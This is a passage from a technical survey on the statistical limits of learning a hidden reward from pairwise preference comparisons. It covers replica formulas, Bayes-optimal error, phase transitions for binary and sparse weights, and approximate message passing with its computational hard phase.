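**Ψ(q)** comes from a single comparison. The student knows part of the score difference, √q·V, but not the rest, √(1 − q)·U, where V and U are independent standard Gaussian variables. Ψ(q) is the average log-probability of the labeller's pick given the known part, which equals minus the student's remaining uncertainty about the pick. At q = 0, both picks are equally likely to the student, so Ψ = −ln 2. At q = 1, only the labeller's noise is left, so Ψ = 0 for an error-free labeller.

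**r·q/2** links the two problems. At the solution the slopes must balance, which requires

q = 2ψ′(r) and r = 2αΨ′(q).

The full set of comparisons is as useful for estimating one weight as a direct reading of that weight with strength r. The strength r depends on q, which measures how well the student knows the other weights. Estimating every weight from a reading of strength r must in turn produce the same q. If several pairs (q, r) satisfy both equations, the correct one has the highest free entropy.

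Let q* be the maximiser. Barbier and colleagues show that q* is the limiting overlap between the true weights and a random draw from the posterior. The best estimate under squared error is the posterior average, whose squared error per weight tends to 1 − q*. Its unnormalised overlap with the true weights is also q*, but averaging shrinks the estimate, so its mean squared weight is only q*. Its cosine with the true weights is therefore ρ = q*/√q* = √q*. With Gaussian difference vectors, the posterior average orders a new pair wrongly with probability arccos(√q*)/π.

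A student who draws one candidate at random from the posterior gets a cosine of only q*, so its error is arccos(q*)/π. When q* is close to one, this error is √2 times the Bayes-optimal error, which explains the ratio between the constants 0.62 and 0.44 quoted earlier.

### What has been proved

Barbier and colleagues proved the formula without using replicas. It holds for generalized linear models under these conditions:

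- The weights are independent draws from a known prior with a finite third moment and at least two possible values.
- The entries of the difference vectors are independent, with mean zero, unit variance and bounded third moments. They need not be Gaussian.
- The outcome depends on the score difference continuously, except at isolated points. This allows both the Bradley-Terry curve and an error-free labeller, whose pick jumps at zero.
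- The outcome is discrete, like a pick, or has a little Gaussian noise added.
- The numbers of comparisons and features both go to infinity while their ratio stays fixed.

They also proved the limits for the overlap and the prediction error. The proof for the overlap requires all moments of the prior to be finite, as they are for Gaussian or ±1 weights. These results hold at every α where the maximiser is unique, which excludes at most a countable set of values. Where q* jumps, two maximisers tie, so α is one of the excluded values.

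Their method is called adaptive interpolation. It connects the original problem to the two single-number problems through a family of intermediate problems, indexed by t from 0 to 1:

1. At t = 0, the student sees the actual comparisons, all of which depend on the same d weights.
2. At t = 1, the student sees a separate noisy reading of each weight and n separate comparisons, each with its own unknown number. The free entropy of this problem breaks up into ψ and αΨ.
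3. In between, the student has a mixture of both kinds of data, and the shared comparisons become weaker as t increases.

The free entropy at t = 0 equals its value at t = 1 minus its total change from t = 0 to t = 1. The rate of change contains the terms needed for the formula and one unwanted remainder. The remainder is the average of a product of two factors, one of which is the difference between the overlap and a chosen function q(t).

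Older interpolation proofs fixed the path in advance, with the strength of the readings growing in proportion to t. Barbier and colleagues instead solve a differential equation to make q(t) equal the average overlap at each t. The remainder then vanishes if the overlap hardly fluctuates around its average. To ensure this, they give the student a small amount of extra information about the weights, and this amount tends to zero as d grows. They show that the variance of the overlap, averaged over the path and over the strength of this extra information, falls at least as fast as d^(−1/8). One choice of path gives a lower bound on the free entropy, and another gives a matching upper bound.

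The argument depends on the equivalence between the true weights and a posterior draw, so it doesn't cover a student with the wrong prior or noise model. The theorem's formula must also still be evaluated numerically. Barbier and colleagues checked that their reported values were stable when they varied the numerical precision, but did not prove bounds on the numerical error.

### A linear reward with Gaussian weights

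The closest case to an ordinary linear reward model has weights drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. Taking the lowest value over r can then be done by hand. It gives r = q/(1 − q), and the formula becomes

free entropy = sup over q of { ½ ln(1 − q) + q/2 + α·Ψ(q) }.

With an error-free labeller, each comparison rules out the half of the sphere of possible reward directions that is inconsistent with the pick. The free entropy is 1/d times the logarithm of the fraction of the sphere that is left. The first two terms become more negative as q grows, because only a small part of the sphere lies close to the teacher. The last term rises with q, because directions close to the teacher are more likely to be consistent with all the picks.

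At one comparison per feature, the expression is −0.693 at q = 0, rises to its maximum of −0.596 at q* = 0.486, and falls to −0.928 at q = 0.9. The maximum corresponds to 0.86 bits per comparison, so 4,096 comparisons provide around 3,500 bits about 4,096 weights. A new comparison provides less than this average, about 0.73 bits, because the student can already partly predict its outcome.

Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, give the general equations for Gaussian weights. For an error-free labeller they reduce to

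α = π · q · √((1 + q)/(1 − q)) / K(q),

where K(q) is the average of 1/F(u·√(q/(1 + q))) over a standard Gaussian u, and F(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. K(q) rises only from 2 at q = 0 to 3.20 at q = 1. The rest of the expression grows from zero to infinity, much faster than K, so each α corresponds to exactly one q and the overlap has no jump.

The overlap is also positive for every α above zero. If q were 0, the balance condition would require r = 0, but at q = 0 the comparisons already provide a reading of strength r = 2α/π. This r is positive because a pick depends on the sign of the score difference, so even one comparison favours some directions over their opposites. With weights restricted to +1 or −1, the overlap is still positive for every α above zero, but it jumps at a larger α.

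The next table compares the error of the Bayes-optimal student with that of the adding-up rule from the first section. The last column is for a Bradley-Terry labeller whose score differences have a standard deviation of one. In every column, an error means ranking two new answers in the opposite order to their true scores. The Bayes-optimal values come from solving the equations numerically.

| Comparisons per feature, α | Bayes-optimal overlap ρ, error-free labeller | Bayes-optimal error, error-free labeller | Adding-up error, error-free labeller | Bayes-optimal error, Bradley-Terry labeller |
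|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 42% | 42% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 32% | 34% | 41% |
| 1 | 0.70 | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 17% | 23% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.97 | 8% | 16% | 26% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.4% | 4% | 7% |

With little data, adding up the labelled difference vectors is almost as good as the best possible method. For small α, both methods have a squared overlap of about 2α/π. The adding-up rule falls behind with more data because it gives every comparison equal weight, including those whose outcome the student could already predict. At α = 1 it still does better than a random draw from the posterior, which gets 34% of new pairs wrong although it agrees with every comparison in the data.

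For large α, the Bayes-optimal error for an error-free labeller is √2/(3.20·α), or about 0.4417/α. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* gives the same constant, rounded to 0.442. It also finds that a student with finitely many features has a slightly lower error than the infinite-feature limit predicts. Aubin and colleagues tested similar formulas for regularised fits, including logistic regression, with 1,000 features. The average error over 20 simulated datasets matched the predictions closely across a wide range of α. They also report that, in this Gaussian case, a fast algorithm can do as well as is statistically possible.

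### Noise near the ties

For a Bradley-Terry labeller, the equations become

q = r/(1 + r), with r = α·c(q).

Here c(q) is the average Fisher information in one pick, after accounting for the student's uncertainty about the score difference. It rises only from 0.171 when the student knows nothing to 0.207 when the student knows almost everything, so the squared overlap is roughly α/(α + 5) over most of the range. The overlap rises from α = 0 onward, without a jump.

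Noise greatly increases the number of comparisons needed to reach a small error. When α is large, the squared error per weight is about 4.8/α, which agrees with the d/n rate, and the share of pairs put in the wrong order is about 0.70/√α. Halving that share therefore takes four times as many comparisons, rather than the twice as many needed with an error-free labeller. Bradley-Terry noise multiplied the number of comparisons needed by the adding-up rule by a constant 3.7. For the Bayes-optimal student, the factor starts at about 3.7 and grows as the target error shrinks. Reaching 4.4% error takes 10 comparisons per feature with an error-free labeller and about 256 with a Bradley-Terry labeller.

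The difference comes from near-ties, which are pairs of almost equal answers. An error-free labeller's pick on such a pair shows exactly which side of the boundary it lies on. As the student's estimate improves, these picks become the only ones the student cannot predict, so they provide nearly all the remaining information. A Bradley-Terry labeller chooses almost at random on these pairs.

Noise that is spread evenly has a milder effect. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, replace a fraction ε of an error-free teacher's labels with random ones, which flips a fraction ε/2 of all labels. They mainly study whether a network can learn the rule and also memorise the random labels, but their data follow the usual teacher-student model with evenly spread noise. The Bayes-optimal error still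 falls in proportion to 1/α because the chance of picking A still jumps at a score difference of zero, so near-ties remain informative. If a third of all picks are flipped, the equations give an error of about 6.2/α for large α.

A labeller who errs on a third of pairs is about as accurate overall as the Bradley-Terry labeller in the table. At α = 100 their comparisons lead to similar errors, about 6% for the first labeller and 7% for the Bradley-Terry labeller. At α = 1,000 the errors are 0.6% and 2.2%. Predicting how many comparisons a very accurate ranking will need therefore requires knowing both a labeller's overall accuracy and whether the mistakes are concentrated on near-ties, as one would expect of people who read carefully.

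### Has anyone applied the method to preference data?

There seems to be no published replica calculation for reward models or direct preference optimization (DPO) on human preference data, though one may exist in a neighbouring literature. The learning curves above are therefore predictions carried over from generalized linear models. DPO trains the language model directly on comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model. The theoretical work on DPO that Liu and colleagues survey includes finite-sample guarantees, which are bounds like those in the previous section, and decompositions of the performance gap between DPO and the two-stage method.

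The results carry over to one simple version of DPO. DPO treats an answer's reward as a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to that under the original model. Suppose the trained model multiplies each answer's original probability by the exponential of a weighted sum of known features, then rescales so that the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. The rescaling factor is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the comparison. This leaves the logistic regression of the first section, with the same Bayes-optimal limit on how well anyone can estimate its weights. In practice, developers use DPO to change the whole network, so the features are not fixed.

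Choosing the best of several answers requires a further calculation. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (Cornacchia, Mignacco and colleagues, 2022) extends the replica calculation and the proofs to labels with more than two possible values. In its model, each input gets a score from each of several weight vectors, and the label identifies the vector with the highest score. A labeller who picks the best of four answers does the reverse, scoring four inputs with a single weight vector. The two problems are equivalent for two options, where only the difference between the scores matters, but with more options their learning curves may differ. The replica steps should still work for the labeller's problem, because each copy would assign four scores to a random set of answers, and those scores would again be jointly Gaussian, with covariances set by the overlaps.

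## When does a hidden reward become recoverable all at once?

Suppose a labeller weighs d considerations equally, and each counts either for an answer or against it. Every weight in the reward is then +1 or −1, and a learner has to find the d signs. Physicists call this model the binary perceptron. In 1990, Györgyi and, in a separate paper, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung used the replica method to show that as the number of error-free comparisons grows, the learner jumps from partial to complete knowledge of the signs. This jump does not occur when the weights are Gaussian.

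### Why there are no near misses

With 4,096 considerations and 4,096 error-free comparisons (α = 1), a candidate with a single wrong sign points in almost exactly the right direction but still disagrees with the labeller on about 1% of pairs. It should therefore contradict about 41 of the comparisons, and the chance that it contradicts none is around 10⁻¹⁸. There are only 4,096 such candidates, so almost certainly none of them fits the data.

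Candidates with a tenth of their signs wrong disagree with the labeller on 20% of pairs, and each has a 10⁻⁴⁰⁸ chance of agreeing with every pick. There are about 10⁵⁷⁶ such candidates, so on average about 10¹⁶⁸ of them fit. The candidates that fit are therefore the true one and a very large group some distance from it, with a gap in between. The gap exists because disagreement grows with the square root of the number of wrong signs, so even a few wrong signs cause many disagreements. Continuous weights leave no gap, because a candidate can be arbitrarily close to the true one.

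In the free-entropy formula of the previous section, the crowd and the truth appear as two separate maxima. One lies at a q below 1 and stands for partial knowledge. The other lies at q = 1 and always has the height −ln 2 ≈ −0.693, because a student who has narrowed 2^d candidates down to one has Z = 2^(−d). The partial-knowledge maximum starts at zero and sinks as comparisons rule out candidates. Solving the equations numerically gives these values:

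| Comparisons per weight, α | Height at partial knowledge | Height at complete knowledge | Error on new pairs at partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.587 | −0.693 | 23% |
| 1.2 | −0.675 | −0.693 | 20% |
| 1.4 | −0.750 | −0.693 | 15% |

The higher maximum determines what the Bayes-optimal student knows. At α = 1, the height difference of 0.106 means that about 2⁶²⁷ candidates still fit the 4,096 picks. The two maxima reach equal height at α ≈ 1.245 in this calculation, and Barbier and colleagues report 1.249. At that point, only the true reward still fits the picks. The overlap jumps from about 0.83 to 1, and the error on new pairs drops from about 19% to zero. Extrapolating the error curve from smaller α would not predict this drop.

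Physicists call this a first-order transition. As when water freezes, the system switches from one of two competing states to the other without passing through anything in between. After the crossing, the partial-knowledge maximum remains as the lower of the two maxima until α ≈ 1.493, and its persistence causes problems for fast algorithms.

*Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, a review of the physics literature, describes a simpler version of the competition, in which the student chooses weights by a random procedure that tolerates many mistakes. The outcome then depends only on the number of candidates at each overlap and their error rate, which are enough to produce a discontinuous transition. A replica calculation shows that the transition persists when the student tolerates no mistakes.

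### Why one comparison per weight is not enough

The student can reach the counting bound of α = 1 only if it can never predict a pick. With ordinary comparisons, however, it starts learning the direction of w from the first pick, so it begins to predict later ones. Just before the jump, a new comparison supplies only about 0.57 bits. The average over all comparisons up to that point is 0.80 bits, so the jump comes at α ≈ 1/0.80 = 1.25.

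A different question wastes nothing. Suppose the labeller says only whether two answers are about equally good or clearly different, with the cut-off placed so that both replies are equally common. This is the "symmetric door" of Barbier and colleagues, and its threshold is exactly α = 1. Until then the student learns nothing at all, so every reply is a surprise and carries a full bit. (The replies cannot distinguish w from −w, but a few ordinary comparisons would settle that.)

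### How firm the threshold is

The formula behind the two maxima is proved, but the value 1.249 still rests on evaluating it numerically.

A cruder argument gives an upper bound on the threshold without using replicas or the formula. If a share f of a candidate's signs is wrong, its overlap with the truth is R = 1 − 2f, and its chance of fitting all n picks is (1 − arccos(R)/π)ⁿ. Multiplying by the number of candidates with that share of wrong signs gives the expected number that fit. Once α exceeds about 1.448, this number goes to zero for every f, so the student recovers every sign with a probability that tends to one. Below α = 1, a counting argument rules out complete recovery. The threshold therefore lies between 1 and 1.448, and the formula's value falls within that range. The upper bound is too high because the expected number is an average over datasets, and it is inflated by rare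 datasets that enormous numbers of wrong candidates happen to fit.

### Noise near ties removes the jump

With a Bradley-Terry labeller, the student can't reach an overlap of exactly 1 at any fixed α. Barbier and colleagues show that complete recovery solves the equations only if the Fisher information in a pick, averaged over score differences, is infinite. It is infinite for an error-free labeller, because the chance of picking A jumps from 0 to 1 at a tie. Any Bradley-Terry noise smooths the jump and makes the information finite.

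A jump to almost complete knowledge can still survive if the noise is small. The calculation is easiest for the Thurstone-Mosteller labeller, who adds Gaussian noise to the score difference and then picks by its sign. If the noise has variance σ² and the score differences have variance one, the function Ψ(q) becomes the error-free Ψ evaluated at q/(1 + σ²). Solving the equations then gives:

| Share of pairs the labeller gets wrong | What happens to the jump |
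|---|---|
| 0% | at α ≈ 1.245, to complete knowledge |
| 1% | at α ≈ 1.32, to almost complete knowledge |
| 2% | at α ≈ 1.41, to almost complete knowledge |
| about 4% | shrinks to nothing, near α ≈ 1.7 |
| more than about 4% | no jump |

As noise increases, it first delays the jump, then shrinks it, and finally turns it into a steep but continuous rise. The Bradley-Terry curve has nearly the same shape as the Gaussian one, so its jump should vanish at about the same accuracy, which corresponds to score differences with a standard deviation of roughly 14 points.

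The noisy labeller of the earlier sections, whose noise has a standard deviation of one point, gets 33% of pairs wrong, which is far beyond the limit. Discrete weights still help a student learning from this labeller, but the improvement is gradual. The share of wrong signs falls roughly exponentially with α, from about 8% at ten comparisons per weight to 1% at 26, whereas the squared error for Gaussian weights falls only as 1/α.

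Randomly flipped picks matter much less, as they did for Gaussian weights, because the probability of picking A still changes abruptly at a tie. The jump to complete knowledge still occurs at any flip rate below 50%, and only its position changes. At a flip rate of 25%, for example, it must come after the counting bound of 5.3 comparisons per weight. The jump therefore occurs even when a labeller is wrong on a random quarter of all pairs, but not when a labeller is wrong on 5% of pairs, nearly all of them close calls.

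Uezu's *On the conditions for the existence of Perfect Learning and power law* locates the boundary between these two kinds of noise. In its model, the chance of a correct pick near a tie exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to |u|^δ, where u is the score difference. Random flips correspond to δ = 0 and Bradley-Terry noise to δ = 1. The student draws candidates at random, with a fixed penalty for each contradicted pick, and recovers every sign at a finite α only if δ is below 1/2. The derivation uses replicas and isn't rigorous, and this student isn't Bayes-optimal. But the Fisher-information condition gives the same boundary, because the slope of the labeller's curve near a tie is proportional to |u|^(δ−1), and the integral of its square is infinite only for δ up to 1/2.

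### Very sparse rewards: all or nothing

An even sharper jump occurs when only a few of many possible considerations matter. Let k of the d weights equal one common value and the rest zero, and let k become a vanishing fraction of d. Niles-Weed and Zadik (2021), in *It was "all" for "nothing"*, prove that for error-free comparisons with Gaussian difference vectors, the critical number is

n* = log₂(number of possible sets of k considerations) ≈ k · log₂(d/k).

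With any fixed percentage fewer comparisons than n*, the best possible squared error tends to that of a student with no data, and with any fixed percentage more, it tends to zero. The theorem holds for every k that is a vanishing fraction of d, and for any yes-or-no question whose two replies are equally likely, including the similar-or-different question above.

The counting bound is exact here. Two randomly chosen small sets of considerations hardly overlap, so almost every wrong candidate agrees with the labeller on only half of all pairs. Each pick therefore removes half of the remaining wrong candidates, and none are left after n* picks.

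The same count suggests why the student knows nothing before n*. To identify one of M candidate rewards from n* = log₂ M picks, the student must gain a full bit from each pick, and it would gain less if it could already partly predict them. A student that succeeds just above n* must therefore know almost nothing just below it. Niles-Weed and Zadik point out that this isn't yet a proof, because the data could still carry useful information that is negligible next to log₂ M. They complete the proof by showing that the difference between the data and pure noise, measured relative to log₂ M, is a convex function of n. This difference is close to zero at n*, so its slope must be close to zero before n*, which rules out a useful estimate.

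Luneau, Macris and Barbier (2020), in *Information theoretic limits of learning a sparse rule*, prove a version for generalized linear models with noise, and they give logistic labels as an example. The critical number becomes

n_c ≈ k · log₂(d/k) / I,

where I is the number of bits that a pick reveals about its own score difference to a student who knows nothing yet. An error-free pick has I = 1, which gives the same threshold as before. For the Bradley-Terry labeller with a standard deviation of one point, I is about 0.135, so the threshold is 7.4 times higher. Noise moves this jump but doesn't remove it, because the number of comparisons per relevant consideration grows as log(d/k), without limit, and eventually averages out any fixed amount of noise. The proof adds a little Gaussian noise to each label, as little as one likes, and requires k to grow faster than d^(8/9). The theorem for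 error-free comparisons has no such restriction.

If the relevant considerations differ in strength, the single jump can split into several. Luneau and colleagues show that when the non-zero weights take a few distinct sizes, the squared error drops at a series of thresholds and stays constant between them, with the larger weights recovered first. Suppose half of the relevant weights are three times as large as the other half. If the comparisons are error-free, their formula implies that the student finds the considerations with larger weights after 0.74 · k log₂(d/k) comparisons, when the squared error falls to 10% of its initial value, and the rest after 1.53 · k log₂(d/k). With many different sizes, the drops would be small and the error curve would look almost smooth.

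These results describe a limit, and real problems can be far from it. With 50 relevant considerations out of 4,096, the threshold for error-free comparisons is about 385. By then, simply adding up the labelled difference vectors already gives an overlap of 0.24. For the Bradley-Terry labeller, the threshold is about 2,850 comparisons, and adding up the vectors reaches an overlap of 0.33 before that. Luneau and colleagues find a similarly gradual change when they hold the fraction of relevant weights fixed. The error still drops near the predicted threshold for error-free comparisons, but it starts falling earlier, and the drop becomes sharper as the fraction shrinks.

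### Would human values produce a jump?

A hidden reward can become recoverable all at once only if its weights are extremely sparse, or if they come from a short list of values and the labeller rarely errs on close calls. Human judgements of AI answers seem unlikely to satisfy these conditions.

Noise in the labels is probably the biggest obstacle. A labeller would have to order about 96% of random pairs correctly by their own values, including close calls. In the sparse-preference experiments described earlier, reward models matched only about two-thirds of held-out human picks. Part of that shortfall comes from the models rather than the labellers, but it would be surprising if all of it did. Labellers also probably make most of their mistakes on close calls.

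Equal, all-or-none weights look implausible too. People care more about accuracy than about tone, and how much more varies with the question. A written rubric of yes-or-no criteria comes closer, but it might have only 20 entries, and with so few unknowns the transition spreads over a wide range of α. Large numbers of considerations arise mainly when the features come from a neural network, and there is no reason to expect a person's considerations to line up with the network's coordinates. A rule that adds five simple considerations can turn into thousands of unequal weights if each consideration is a mixture of the network's features. A student who knew the mixture could undo it, but the mixture is usually unknown.

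Some sparsity is plausible, but not extreme sparsity. In the same experiments, the fit that favoured zeros kept fewer than a tenth of the features. If about 5% of features mattered, the error-free threshold would be around 0.29 comparisons per feature. The adding-up rule already has an overlap of 0.39 at that point.

The student must also know, and use, the fact that the weights are discrete or sparse. A method that allows any real weights can't single out the candidate with all signs correct, and its error falls smoothly even when the teacher's weights are all +1 or −1. Gradual improvement is therefore the better default expectation for human comparisons. Sudden recovery is more plausible when the labeller is a program that applies a long, fixed list of equally weighted rules without error, and the student knows which features the rules refer to.

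## Can a fast algorithm reach the statistical limit?

The Bayes-optimal student averages over every candidate reward. With 10,000 weights of +1 or −1 there are 2^10,000 candidates, too many for any computer to average over directly. Approximate message passing (AMP), the fast algorithm from the first section, approximates the average in a few dozen passes over the data, and theorists can predict its accuracy exactly in high dimension. When the weights are Gaussian, AMP is as accurate as the Bayes-optimal student. When the weights are +1 or −1 and the labeller makes no errors, AMP needs about 20% more comparisons than the statistical limit, and nobody knows whether another fast method could succeed with fewer than AMP.

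### How AMP uses the comparisons

AMP keeps an estimate ŵᵢ and a variance vᵢ for every weight. The variance measures how uncertain the estimate is. All estimates start at 0 and all variances at 1. AMP then alternates between two updates, which Barbier and colleagues give for any generalized linear model. As in the replica calculation, the weights have a mean square of one and the score difference is ⟨w, x⟩/√d.

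The first update goes from weights to comparisons. For each comparison, AMP predicts the score difference,

ω = ⟨ŵ, x⟩/√d − V·g_old,

where V is the average of the variances and the last term is a correction explained below. Before the labeller's pick, AMP treats the true score difference as Gaussian with mean ω and variance V. The pick shifts the mean, and AMP records the shift as

g = (mean after the pick − ω) / V.

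If the prediction lies two standard deviations from a tie and the labeller makes no errors, g is small when the labeller's pick agrees with the prediction and 43 times as large when it disagrees.

The second update goes from comparisons back to weights. For each weight, AMP adds up the shifts from all n comparisons, each multiplied by that comparison's value of the feature:

Rᵢ = ŵᵢ + (1/λ) · Σ xᵢg/√d, where λ = α · (average of g²).

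In high dimension, Rᵢ behaves like the true weight plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/λ. The new estimate is the expected value of the weight given Rᵢ. For Gaussian weights, this is λRᵢ/(1 + λ). For weights of +1 or −1, it is tanh(λRᵢ), which is close to ±1 when |λRᵢ| is large and close to 0 when it is small.

In the first round every prediction is zero, so every g is 0.80 times the label, and R is proportional to the sum of the labelled difference vectors. AMP therefore begins with the adding-up rule. In later rounds, AMP gives little weight to comparisons whose outcome it already predicts.

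The correction term prevents double counting. A comparison with shift g moves weight i by about vᵢxᵢg/√d in the second update. In the next round, these changes together shift the predicted score difference for the same comparison by about V·g. Without a correction, the prediction would agree with the pick partly because the pick had already been used to compute it. Subtracting V·g, which physicists call the Onsager term, removes this feedback.

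With 10,000 features and 13,500 comparisons, one round takes about 270 million multiplications, well under a second on an ordinary computer.

### A recursion that predicts the overlap

Let q be the unnormalised overlap ⟨ŵ, w⟩/d after a given round. As d grows, the next value depends only on the current one:

r = 2αΨ′(q), then q_new = 2ψ′(r).

This recursion is called state evolution. Its two equations are the balance conditions from the replica formula, which AMP in effect solves by repeated substitution. For weights of +1 or −1 and an error-free labeller they become

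r = α·K(q) / (π√(1 − q²)), then q_new = average of tanh(r + √r·z),

where z is a standard Gaussian variable and K is the function defined for Gaussian weights. The cosine ρ between the estimate and the truth is √q.

State evolution provably holds for any fixed number of rounds. *A unifying tutorial on Approximate Message Passing* (Feng, Venkataramanan and colleagues, 2021) traces the key step of the proof to Bolthausen's work on a spin-glass model. The tutorial covers Gaussian data, and other work extends the result to independent non-Gaussian entries. Real reward models have correlated features, which need a different recursion tailored to the spectrum of the data matrix.

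Both functions in the recursion are increasing, so q rises from zero until it reaches the first value that the recursion leaves unchanged. Barbier and colleagues point out that these fixed points are the critical points of the free-entropy formula, so AMP stops at the maximum nearest q = 0. If the formula has only one maximum, that maximum determines the Bayes-optimal error, and AMP attains it. If there are two, AMP stops at the one with the smaller overlap, even when the other maximum is higher.

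Gaussian weights always give a single maximum, so a fast algorithm can achieve the Bayes-optimal errors listed for them in the earlier table.

### The hard phase with 10,000 weights

With 10,000 weights of +1 or −1 and an error-free labeller, the statistical threshold of 1.249 corresponds to about 12,500 comparisons and AMP's threshold of 1.493 to about 14,900. Below 12,500 comparisons, AMP is still optimal because the maximum at partial knowledge is higher. Between the two thresholds, the maximum at complete knowledge is higher, but AMP stops before reaching it.

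The table shows what the recursion predicts for one sample size inside the hard phase and one above it.

| Rounds of AMP | Overlap ρ with 13,500 comparisons | Overlap ρ with 15,500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 25 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

With 13,500 comparisons, AMP ends with about 830 of the 10,000 signs wrong and puts 16% of new pairs in the wrong order, and more rounds don't help. Yet in this range the true reward is almost certainly the only one that fits all the picks, and anyone who guessed it could check it with a single pass over the data. The recursion would also lead to complete recovery if AMP started with at most about 1% of the signs wrong.

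With 15,500 comparisons, progress slows after the first few rounds because the partial-knowledge maximum has only just disappeared and the free entropy is still nearly flat where it was. After about 20 rounds the overlap grows faster again, and the last errors vanish within a few more rounds.

Physicists who studied this model around 1990 had already found that one solution of their equations disappears at α ≈ 1.493, but they did not connect this value to algorithms. One group found signs of trapping up to at least α ≈ 1.628 and speculated that methods which sample candidates at random would fail below that point. AMP succeeds from α ≈ 1.493, so a barrier to random sampling need not stop other kinds of algorithms.

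Asking a more informative question can widen the gap. For the earlier labeller who says only whether two answers are similar or clearly different, the statistical threshold is α = 1. But w and −w fit these replies equally well, so adding up the labelled vectors gives no information about the direction of w, and AMP's estimate stays at zero unless something breaks the symmetry. Even with a small nudge to break it, AMP does no better than guessing below α ≈ 1.36 and recovers the whole rule only from about 1.566, Barbier and colleagues find. For 10,000 weights, the hard phase runs from 10,000 to nearly 15,700 replies. Barbier and colleagues also trained a neural network with two hidden layers on this problem, and it learned the rule only approximately, even with a much larger training set.

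### What noise does to the hard phase

Noise near ties narrows the hard phase and then removes it. For the labeller with Gaussian noise from the previous section, solving the same equations gives these ranges:

| Share of pairs the labeller gets wrong | Statistical jump, α | AMP's threshold, α | Width of the hard phase for d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 1.49 | about 2,400 comparisons |
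| 1% | 1.32 | 1.50 | about 1,800 |
| 2% | 1.41 | 1.52 | about 1,100 |
| more than about 4% | none | none | none |

AMP therefore achieves the Bayes-optimal error at every α for the earlier labeller who gets a third of random pairs wrong, mostly close calls. This holds even when the weights are +1 or −1. If human judgements resemble this labeller's, computing time does not limit learning in the model with known, independent features.

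Randomly flipping answers never removes the jump to complete knowledge, so a hard phase exists at any flip rate below 50%. A program that applies a fixed list of rules could produce such data if some of its answers were corrupted in transit.

### Is the hard phase hard for other methods?

Barbier and colleagues suspect that no efficient algorithm beats AMP in the hard phase. No one can prove this yet, because a proof would also settle P versus NP. Theorists instead prove that particular classes of algorithm fail.

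The result closest to the reward problem concerns first-order methods, which include gradient descent, its accelerated versions and AMP. In each step, these methods multiply by the data matrix or its transpose and apply simple functions to the entries of the product. Celentano, Montanari and Wu proved in 2020 that, for regression with independent Gaussian data and for estimating low-rank matrices, no first-order method has a lower error than the best form of AMP after the same number of steps. The theorem assumes some regularity conditions and a number of steps that stays fixed as the dimension d grows. It does not rule out lower error from methods that take many more steps as d grows, or from methods that are not first-order.

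AMP doesn't always do better than those. Wein describes the planted clique problem, where the task is to find k nodes that are all connected to one another in an otherwise random network of N nodes. AMP works when k exceeds √(N/e), about 0.61√N. Slower polynomial-time methods work when k is any fixed multiple of √N, however small. AMP is also clearly worse than some spectral methods at finding a signal hidden in a noisy three-dimensional array of numbers.

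A broader test considers estimators in which each weight is a low-degree polynomial in the data. The adding-up rule is an example, since it sums products of one label and one feature. A polynomial of degree D in N variables has roughly N^D terms, so a higher degree usually takes longer to compute. Theorists treat polynomials of degree up to about log N as a stand-in for polynomial-time algorithms, partly because many spectral methods need about log N matrix multiplications. Wein lists dozens of problems in which low-degree polynomials fail exactly where known fast algorithms fail.

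Most of these results show how the required amount of data scales with the dimension d, but not the constant factor. That is too coarse for the binary reward, whose hard phase lies between 1.249d and 1.493d. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, call such gaps "at the level of constants" an open direction. Their example is a single hidden direction in a Gaussian noise matrix. Researchers widely believe that AMP reaches the best threshold there, but the lower bounds cover only polynomials of constant degree, not logarithmic degree. Wein's list includes perceptrons only in a version without a teacher, so the low-degree evidence for the binary reward's hard phase is indirect.

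The link between degree and running time is a conjecture. Hopkins proposed a precise version in 2018 for a class of noisy, symmetric testing problems, and a 2025 paper refuted it with a problem built from an error-correcting code. Low-degree polynomials may also fail on some ordinary problems that fast algorithms can solve. *Sharp Online Hardness for Large Balanced Independent Sets* (Dhawan, Kızıldağ and Maitra, 2025) reports a conjecture that low-degree polynomials cannot find certain sets of unconnected nodes in a dense random network, although a simple greedy method can.

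Statistical-query algorithms can request only averages over the data, not individual comparisons, and an adversary can shift each answer by about as much as sampling noise would. This model suits independent comparisons, and theorists have used it to prove strong lower bounds for many learning problems. But the bounds are not very informative about constant factors, because the adversary is more powerful than real sampling noise. With 10,000 weights and 13,500 error-free comparisons, the average of the label times one feature has an expected value of ±0.0080, and sampling noise is about 0.0086, so an adversary can hide the sign of every such average. Real sampling noise is independent across features, so combining the 10,000 weak signals still gives a useful overlap with the true weights. Wein considers statistical queries reliable for telling polynomial from super-polynomial amounts of data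 in learning problems, but not for locating sharp thresholds.

The overlap gap property holds if any two good candidates are either close together or far apart, with none at intermediate distances. When there is a teacher, a related gap between the teacher and the other good candidates blocks methods that change a candidate a little at a time, such as greedy search and some random walks, because they would have to pass through worse candidates. The previous section showed that the binary reward has a gap of this kind. Other fast methods can sometimes succeed despite such a gap, however. In the planted clique problem, the corresponding analysis predicts failure for clique sizes k below about N^(2/3), but other fast methods succeed down to √N. Maleki and colleagues note that a different objective function removes the obstacle in that problem.

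A lower bound on polynomial time would still leave open which methods are practical, because polynomial-time methods can be unusable. Maleki and colleagues quote an estimate that the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful method, would need about a petabyte of memory at degree 6 with only 100 variables.

### Fitting the data without finding the teacher

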